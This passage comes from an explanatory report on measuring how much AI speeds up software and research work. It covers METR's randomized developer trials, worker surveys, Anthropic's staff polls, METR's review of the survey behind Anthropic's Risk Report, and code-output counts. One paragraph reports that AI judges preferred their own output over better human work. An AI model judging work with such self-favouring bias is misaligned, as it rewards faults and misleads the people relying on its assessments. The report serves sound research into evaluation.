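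The time needed to repair rejected drafts is also too short to explain the slowdown in the randomized trial by itself. In the August comparison, a maintainer finishes a task of average length in 78 minutes. If repairing the agent's draft takes 42 minutes, the developer breaks even when writing the prompt, waiting and reading the draft take 36 minutes. Those steps would have to take 51 minutes to make the developer 19% slower. Programmers in the trial did spend time on such steps, and METR's repair estimates may be too low, since its staff could see the right answer. But on these figures, an unmergeable draft could still have saved time. METR wrote only that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

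### Adding the missing standards

Many of the faults look easy to fix. A developer can tell an agent to write documentation or follow the project's style, and can send a patch back with comments, as maintainers do with human contributors. The models in METR's studies had no chance to revise their work in response to such comments. METR used a basic agent in the August comparison and suggested that project-specific instructions with good examples might close part of the gap. It also expected better prompting to solve many of the problems in the maintainer study, and did not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

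Standards for code also depend on the job. The projects in both studies are large and have many contributors, so untidy code makes them harder to maintain. A researcher who writes a script for one experiment and then deletes it can do without most of the documentation. For that kind of work, the automatic score may be more accurate, as long as the tests cover what matters.

Building the standards into a benchmark, or into training, is harder because a program can't easily judge whether code is readable or an experiment is worth running. The obvious substitute is an AI judge. In August 2025, METR considered it an open question whether AI judges can give useful feedback on such work, in which case the gap between tests and human review need not last. Hong's results from November 2026 are discouraging because the models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a judge with that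 preference would reward the faults it was supposed to catch.

When a person checks the work, the time saved depends on how easily they can find the faults. Missing documentation is obvious, and the 26-minute repairs in METR's comparison mostly fixed faults of that kind. To find the error in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, a reviewer would have had to ask why so many runs had come back empty and then look at the settings. If the reviewer had accepted the finding, the draft would have saved time that day, but any later experiment that relied on the finding would have started from a false result.

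## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

Timing people at their own work captures the time spent checking and repairing AI output, but it doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. A developer fixes a given bug only once, with or without AI, so only one of the two times can be measured. Randomized trials get around this by randomly choosing which of many tasks or people get AI, then comparing the two groups.

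### The first trials of coding assistants

Early trials found large gains. In 2023, Peng and colleagues timed developers writing a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types, were 56% faster. Cui and colleagues later ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. According to a summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more.

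Becker and colleagues doubted that such results show how much AI helps with ordinary work. A simple web server probably resembles much of the code that models are trained on. The field experiments used real work but measured output, such as the number of pull requests, which a developer can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The early trials also rarely tested a model more capable than GPT-4.

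### METR's trial of early 2025

For their own trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR asked them to split any task longer than two hours into smaller ones. The developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and how long without. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether they could use AI on it. Of the 246 tasks they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. Because the developers had defined every task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into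 more tasks afterwards.

On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscriptions and gave each developer basic training. On the other tasks, developers could use a search engine. They did the tasks in any order, submitted each change for the project's usual review and made any corrections the reviewer wanted. They reported how long they worked before and after the review, and usually recorded their screens.

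METR did not simply compare the average times of the two groups, because chance had made the tasks with AI slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. METR adjusted for this by fitting the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* *A* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and *A* is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The term *ε* covers everything else that makes one task slower than another. For two tasks with the same forecast, *e*^*β* is the ratio of the expected time with AI to the expected time without it. The estimate of *β* was about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%.

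The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore not overwhelming. The interval for the slowdown starts just above zero, and an alternative method that accounts for chance in which 16 people took part gives a somewhat wider interval. The evidence against a large speedup in this setting is much stronger, because even the low end of the interval is far from the speedup everyone had expected.

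### What the developers believed

Before randomization, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts payment for accurate predictions. The economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

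The developers estimated that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it. The measured ratio was 1.19, so they overestimated their task speedup by a factor of about 1.5. They had done the work themselves, but had never seen how long the same task would have taken in the other condition. Researchers make the same kind of judgment in surveys, so METR's result is a reason to distrust the size of the speedups they report.

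The developers expected AI to save them time on average, when it actually slowed them down, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks it would help with most. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also correlated with the actual times, with correlations of about 0.6.

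### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of tasks, and found evidence for five. They cautioned that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the five are plausible but not established.

Two of the five factors concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them more on kinds of tasks they had often done before, and on tasks they could complete from memory. One developer said that on a specialized part of the code that he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line an old version of the software still needed. The models lacked this knowledge and often behaved like new contributors.

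A third cause was the size of the projects. Developers reported that the models sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code, and that finding and undoing those edits took time.

The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recorded tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleanup and waiting take about 15 minutes. That is less than the 19-minute difference, and AI also reduced the time spent writing code and looking things up, so other activities must account for the rest. The recordings show time spent writing prompts and somewhat more idle time. METR labeled the shorter recordings first,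 so these proportions may not hold for longer tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described losing much of the benefit of AI by using social media while a prompt ran, but added that this was much less true during the trial.

The fifth cause, excessive optimism, helps explain why the slowdown lasted. Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed it was slowing them down, but they believed it was saving them time and kept using it.

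For ten other explanations, the evidence was mixed or too thin:

| Possible explanation | What the trial found |
|---|---|
| The trial encouraged people to overuse AI | Several developers said so, but there was no clear difference between them and those who used AI as usual |
| The tasks were unusual | They were normal work, but shorter than average, and left out reviewing and design discussions |
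| Developers did more on each task when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, a difference that could be chance; those who reported doing more were slowed less |
| Developers did the tasks without AI when they had more energy | They chose the order themselves, but nobody reported doing this |
| Heavy AI users declined to take part | Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but METR couldn't rule it out |
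| Developers accepted slower work because it was easier | 69% kept using Cursor after the trial; opinions on effort were mixed |
| First drafts made with AI were worse | Corrections after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be chance |
| Developers used AI badly | There was no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor |
| Waiting for AI took too long | It took 4% of their time, and few saw it as a major problem |
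| The tools did not get the most from the models | Methods such as generating many answers and picking the best went untested |

Only two developers in METR's trial, which found a slowdown, were known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, too few to show whether long practice helps. One appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. The other told METR after the paper came out that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks lowered the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Practice with AI might also make a person slower without it, which would make the speedup look larger.

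Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor did not explain the slowdown. Developers in the trial mostly used leading models of the time. They rarely broke the rules on AI use. Screen recordings showed AI use in three of 54 tasks that forbade it, and METR had already excluded one developer for widespread cheating. Among developers who finished every assigned task, the slowdown was 21%. Other statistical methods gave similar results. Timing tasks from the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports for the same tasks.

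### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The data covered 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Many of the new projects were smaller and less mature. By then, many developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex. As before, a coin flip decided whether each task allowed AI.

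| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the interval from the first trial, though the central estimates are far apart. Some people nevertheless reported the 18% as a measured productivity gain, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected them. METR (2026) thought AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but based this partly on conversations with them. It called the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

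The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them than before refused to do half their work without it, so the trial lost some of those who expected AI to help them most. Between 30% and 50% of the participants surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

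METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thought higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that lower pay had probably contributed. Pay of $150 an hour better compensates a developer for giving up AI for half of a project.

### How missing tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 1 hour 54 minutes each, a saving of 5%, and the other four take half an hour each. The total time falls from 20 hours to 13 hours 24 minutes, a saving of 33%.

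If the developer keeps the last four tasks out of the trial, only the first six are randomized, and the trial finds a saving of 5%. The randomization is sound, and the answer is correct for the tasks in the trial. Collecting hundreds more tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 5% but would not move it closer to 33%. A trial also underestimates the saving if the developers who gain most refuse to take part.

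This bias lowers the measured speedup only if developers withhold the tasks on which AI actually saves the most time. The first trial gives some reason to think they do, because its developers could tell which tasks AI would help with more, even though they misjudged the average effect.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them if they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One developer finished none of his tasks in that group. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time without AI is based on the faster tasks and is too short, which again makes AI seem less useful. METR's equation corrects for this only to the extent that the developers' forecasts predicted which tasks would be slow.

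Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. A developer might spend 5 minutes giving an agent instructions, 50 minutes on other work while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the result. The task then takes 65 minutes by the clock but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. When several agents run at once, these periods overlap, and a developer who records the full time for each task counts the same time more than once. Some participants told METR that this made their time hard to report. METR considered the problem less severe than the missing people and tasks, but regarded the times as unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

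Together, these problems led METR to treat its estimates as a likely lower bound. It did not put a number on the true effect.

### Differences between tasks and developers

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. The average saving was 6% across all the tasks that METR released, 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This difference is consistent with developers withholding the tasks that gain most from AI, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it made the difference larger.

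TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a time saving of 25%. To gauge how much selection might bias the results, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that the missing half resembled the most favorable cases observed. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or a task speedup of 1.25. TFD presented this as a rough exercise, not a best guess.

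The assumption of one half is probably too high. The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, and METR thought the selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. But AI could also have saved far more time on the missing tasks than on any group in the data. Suppose a quarter of tasks are missing, all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 6% of the time on those in the trial. If AI saves 25% on the missing ones, the overall saving is about 11%. If it saves 90%, as with the 20-hour job that takes two hours with AI, the overall saving is 27%. The trial can't distinguish between these cases because the developers never submitted the missing tasks.

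### From open-source software to AI research

METR (2025) worried that people would take the first result to mean that AI tools were generally not useful. Most of the causes that Becker and colleagues identified depend on the setting, and the team considered its result compatible with large speedups on small, new projects or in unfamiliar code. A researcher who writes a short script to test an idea is often doing that kind of work. An engineer who has spent years on a company's main training code is closer to the developers in the trial.

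About 40 of the 246 tasks in the first trial were on machine learning software, namely the libraries flair, scikit-learn and transformers, and GPT-NeoX, a program for training language models. That is too few for a separate estimate. The work also consisted of maintaining tools that researchers use, rather than choosing, running and interpreting experiments.

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. The result is good evidence of how those models affected experts working in familiar code, but it can't be used as an estimate for late 2026. Becker and colleagues said it didn't rule out a speedup from later models in the same setting.

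Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If the invented researcher's 16 hours of weekly coding took 19% longer, her 40-hour week would grow by about three hours, or 8%.

The trial also did not measure the value of the work. Fixing the tasks in advance made the comparison of times fair, but excluded any benefit from choosing different tasks because AI is available. In the follow-up, some developers said they had started to take on work that suited agents. Some also said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they had used AI. The same task may therefore produce results of different value with and without AI, which a comparison of hours would miss.

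### New designs and a pilot on a research task

METR proposed several ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade developers to follow the rules. It also suggested randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise, because a trial with 57 developers would have 57 random assignments instead of more than 800.

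METR also planned to use questionnaires, tests of agents working alone, and records of how people use AI. In February 2026, it published an attempt to set an upper limit on the productivity gain from AI, using 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code. These methods are easier to repeat as models improve, because nobody has to give up AI. But without random assignment, researchers need another way to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

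Researchers can also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose tasks that suit or don't suit AI. But the task then comes from outside their own work, so they lack the familiarity with the code that probably contributed to the slowdown in 2025. Because each person can do a given task only once, differences in skill between participants also add noise.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, an online proposal, recommends repeating such tests for every new model. It estimates that 50 tasks, each taking a person with AI about an hour, would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. To keep the cost down, people would do the tasks only with AI, and the testers would estimate the time without it. For example, the proposal estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours to write without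 AI. If the true figure were 40 hours, the test would report twice the real speedup. Such errors would matter less when comparing models on the same tasks, since each model's speedup would be wrong by the same factor.

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial that compares AI researchers doing their own research with and without AI. METR had 61 machine learning experts attempt the seven research tasks in RE-Bench, but it did so to compare them with AI agents working alone. The closest thing to a trial of AI-assisted research is a pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026.

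In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

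This design avoids two of the follow-up's problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to decline to take part, and only active human time is counted, so waiting for an agent doesn't inflate the result. The design also accounts for differences in quality, because METR compared the time needed to reach the same performance. But the pilot used a single optimization task, a kind of task that current models do well. A task that required participants to choose the research question might give a very different figure.

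The 1.8 is also a comparison between two models. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 gave them no advantage, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times as fast. To measure the speedup over working alone, METR would need a third group working without AI, and would again have to find people willing to join it.

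## Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Surveys are cheap and, unlike trials, don't require people who will work without AI. A company can also run a survey about a model that outsiders have never used. But respondents have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial got this wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

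Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

One question concerned speed, or how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3 times as long. METR also asked about value in three ways:

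- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The answers to the first and third should match, because someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected the second question to give the highest figures, since several people can't divide one person's work perfectly, but found no clear sign of this. The phrasing of a question can therefore shift the result by a substantial part of the gain being measured.

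METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 1.3 estimate is close to what developers in METR's first trial forecast at the time, though AI was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, so 1.3 may still be right for the survey respondents, but its similarity to the earlier forecast isn't evidence that it is.

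The respondents were not representative. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Respondents who used AI more, or who used Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains. Practice may help, or people who believe in AI may use it more.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that their answers were more accurate because they know about the gap between perceived and measured speedups. But they may have overcorrected for that gap, or AI may help less with the work they do.

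METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail for METR to judge.

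Respondents also said how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of salary. That is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considered it weak evidence. An employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer, and METR had to estimate the salaries with Claude Opus 4.6. Some respondents offered more than their estimated pay.

### Why speed exceeds value

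METR gave the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose the site takes her 4 hours of a 40-hour week, would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and is the only work AI affects. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so her speedup is 3.9. But without AI she would have spent those 4 hours on her research, and the week might have been worth almost as much. She could truthfully answer 3.9 to the question about speed and barely more than 1 to the question about value.

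METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between the two medians wasn't larger. Speed can also understate AI's benefit when AI enables valuable work that a person could not have done at all.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, interviewed 53 people, and analyzed records of how they used Claude Code. It found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were minor fixes that people would normally put off. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* dates the survey to August 2025 and reports that 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

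Staff in that study reported using Claude for about 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) gives the figures for a year earlier as 28% and 20%. If the percentages of work refer to the time it would have taken without Claude, Amdahl's law implies that the part done with Claude went about 2.5 times as fast in the first year and 2.25 times as fast in the second. The increase in productivity would then come entirely from using Claude for more of the work, rather than from a larger speedup on each task.

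### Anthropic's surveys from model to model

Anthropic has also surveyed smaller groups of staff about individual models and published the results in its system cards. The table shows percentage gains as factors, so a 100% gain appears as 2.

| Model | Respondents | Median speedup | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | 1.25 | 1.4 |
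| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 staff, including people in general research and infrastructure roles | 2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130 staff from across the research teams | about 4 | about 4 (geometric mean) |

Anthropic asked the question differently for each model. For its *System Card* on Sonnet 4.5, researchers who had used early versions for some weeks estimated their overall productivity boost. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had participants spend more than two hours testing the model on their own work and taking notes before they gave a figure. The Mythos Preview question was the most precise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) explains that respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of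 projects they would have been working on anyway. That last condition is meant to exclude work like the academic's website.

The median estimate did not change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the mean fell, but this doesn't show that progress had stalled. Anthropic deliberately surveyed fewer heavy users the second time, and noted that the estimates were more modest than in earlier surveys, when it had sought out such users. With so few respondents, one person can also change the mean a lot. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, with a mean of 152% that would have been about 115% without the highest answer.

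Some of the reported gain came from the software around the model. Four of the seven researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 survey credited most of their boost to Claude Code rather than the new model. Most of those surveyed about Opus 4.5 would rather have given up the model than Claude Code. A rise from one survey to the next may therefore reflect better tools or people learning to use them.

### The survey behind the February 2026 Risk Report

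Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic had relied on automatic tests to show that its models fell short of this threshold, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. It therefore based its decision mainly on the answers of the 16 staff members. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

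Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

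Anthropic relied on this result in its Risk Report of February 2026, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that spring, the reviewers found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. They considered two of its problems significant:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers.
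- METR's trials had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work accurately. It was especially doubtful that they could judge what better tools might get out of a model they had not used for long.

METR rated the small sample as a minor issue, along with two features of the survey that could have made answers more reassuring. The survey began by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk, so those who had been too dismissive did not get a similar chance to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but found nothing in them to suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

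One of the five people never said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted this person's missing answer as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer. METR dropped the point when it updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

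Even with better answers, the argument would have had a gap. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast before models reached the threshold.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had been using it for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk further but would not have been enough alone. With only the published evidence,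 METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The outside evidence was available only because METR finished its review more than two months after the model's release. A company deciding whether a new model is safe to release can't wait for the public to try it.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people the replacement question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected that following up would have lowered the numbers.

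### The dispute over the fourfold figure

The much larger productivity poll on Mythos Preview drew more attention. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it took the figure of about 4x seriously and that the figure matched its own experience with the model, but it did not include the wording of the question. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that readers couldn't tell what the number meant or how much Anthropic believed it, and that there was almost no other direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research.

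Greenblatt thought a true researcher speedup of 4 very unlikely, because it would have had consequences well beyond the survey. By his estimate, it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a dramatic acceleration. If he came to believe it, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported, while Greenblatt estimated that it would take a researcher speedup of about 5.3. If he is right, Anthropic's calm about the result makes sense only if the 4 that staff reported was something weaker than a researcher speedup.

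His own guess was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in it, and believed that estimates from Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4. His guess also depends on personal judgment, since it draws on his conversations with staff and his own use of AI models. His argument about consequences depends on his conversion from researcher speedup to progress, which he called uncertain.

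In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. The median respondent in the company's staff survey, published that month, reported a much larger gain of 100%. The two figures may not describe the same thing, since Amodei seems to have meant the company's work as a whole.

Anthropic later published the wording of the poll and interpreted the result more cautiously. In *When AI builds itself*, it expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Anthropic's investigations of individual discoveries also suggest that staff can overestimate the model's contribution. During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own.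 Anthropic found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Two rough checks give figures between 1.55 and 4. Dividing the staff's answer by the 1.5 from METR's first trial gives about 2.7, although the developers in that trial used much weaker models on very different work. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output was more than 2. So a researcher speedup of 2 to 3 seems more likely than 4, but none of these estimates is good enough to rule out 1.55.

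### From four to twelve

By autumn 2026, staff were giving far higher figures. Cotra reported in November that people at Anthropic were informally describing an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. These reports are weaker evidence than the March poll because they didn't come from a survey with a known sample and a fixed question. Cotra found the figure notable because it was close to her own estimate of about 10, which she had worked out from the pace of Anthropic's progress. She called that estimate very uncertain, and it depends on assumptions about how researchers' labor turns into better models.

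Greenblatt's figure for the spring and Cotra's for the autumn are hard to reconcile. If both are right, the true speedup rose more than sixfold in about seven months, while the staff's own estimates only tripled. That would mean staff greatly overstated the speedup in March and hardly overstated it at all by November. More likely, at least one of the outside estimates is far off.

Self-reports could still reveal a trend even if they are always too high. Suppose Anthropic's staff always overstate their speedup by the same factor. A rise in the reported speedup from 4 to 12 would then mean that the true speedup had tripled, whether that factor was 1.5 or 2.6. Someone watching for automation could learn a lot from this without knowing the true speedup.

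The error is unlikely to stay constant, though, because the gap between speed and value tends to widen as AI improves. With coding three times as fast, the invented researcher had a speedup of 1.8 on her new work and 1.55 in value. If coding becomes ten times as fast and she still spends 16 hours a week on it, the week's work would take 184 hours by hand, a speedup of 4.6. Her speedup in value would rise only to about 2.5. Her answers to a question about speed would be accurate both times, but they would grow by a factor of 2.6 while the value of her work grew by a factor of 1.6.

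Anthropic's survey results also can't be compared directly across models, because both the respondents and the questions changed. The March poll, with its condition about projects that people would have worked on regardless, would be a better baseline, but only if later polls keep the same wording and survey similar staff.

### More reliable surveys

METR advised AI companies to ask about value and to survey managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view than the individuals doing the work. Greenblatt suggested that an outside organization run the same surveys at every AI company. He cared less about a representative sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means. But such people are few and likely to know one another's opinions, so their answers may agree for reasons that have little to do with the facts.

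A survey could also have some respondents work without AI. METR proposed asking people how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools, then taking the tools away from some of them for a month. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost their tools would learn from experience what working without AI is like. At an AI company, however, the people who would have to approve the study may now think the answer isn't worth a month without AI.

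METR also wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027, it could compare the gain they report then with the factor of 2.5 they predicted a year earlier. A large difference would show how far respondents' expectations can be trusted, but a match would not prove either figure right, since the same bias could affect both.

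## Counts of code written and software released

Version control software logs the author, date and size of every change to a company's code, so counts of code don't depend on people's memory and judgment as surveys do. In June 2026, Anthropic reported from its own records that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of the year as in 2021 to 2024.

Output per person is the number of lines merged into Anthropic's codebase divided by the number of active contributors, meaning people who had written a merged change in the previous twelve months. It was flat through the company's first four years and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the pre-2025 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the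 merged lines, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code. But some of the new code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

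### From eight times the code to a researcher speedup

In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's figure to estimate the researcher speedup there. He divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumed that AI speeds up only the coding. The value of the researcher's output is then

*Y* = [*β* *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) *N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Its symbols have the following meanings:

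- *Y* is the value of the output, as a multiple of its level before AI.
- *C* and *N* are the amounts of code and of other work, also as multiples of their old levels.
- *β* is the share of working time that went to coding before AI.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher *σ* is, the better one replaces the other.

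Suppose AI lets a researcher write *g* times as much code per hour. Her working hours stay the same, and Kwa assumed that she divides them so as to make *Y* as large as possible. The highest value she can reach is the researcher speedup, *U*:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

Outsiders don't know *g*. They know only *M*, the factor by which total code output rose, which also depends on how much time people now spend coding. When researchers divide their time in the best way,

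*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

Once *β* and *σ* have values, setting *M* to 8 determines both *g* and *U*.

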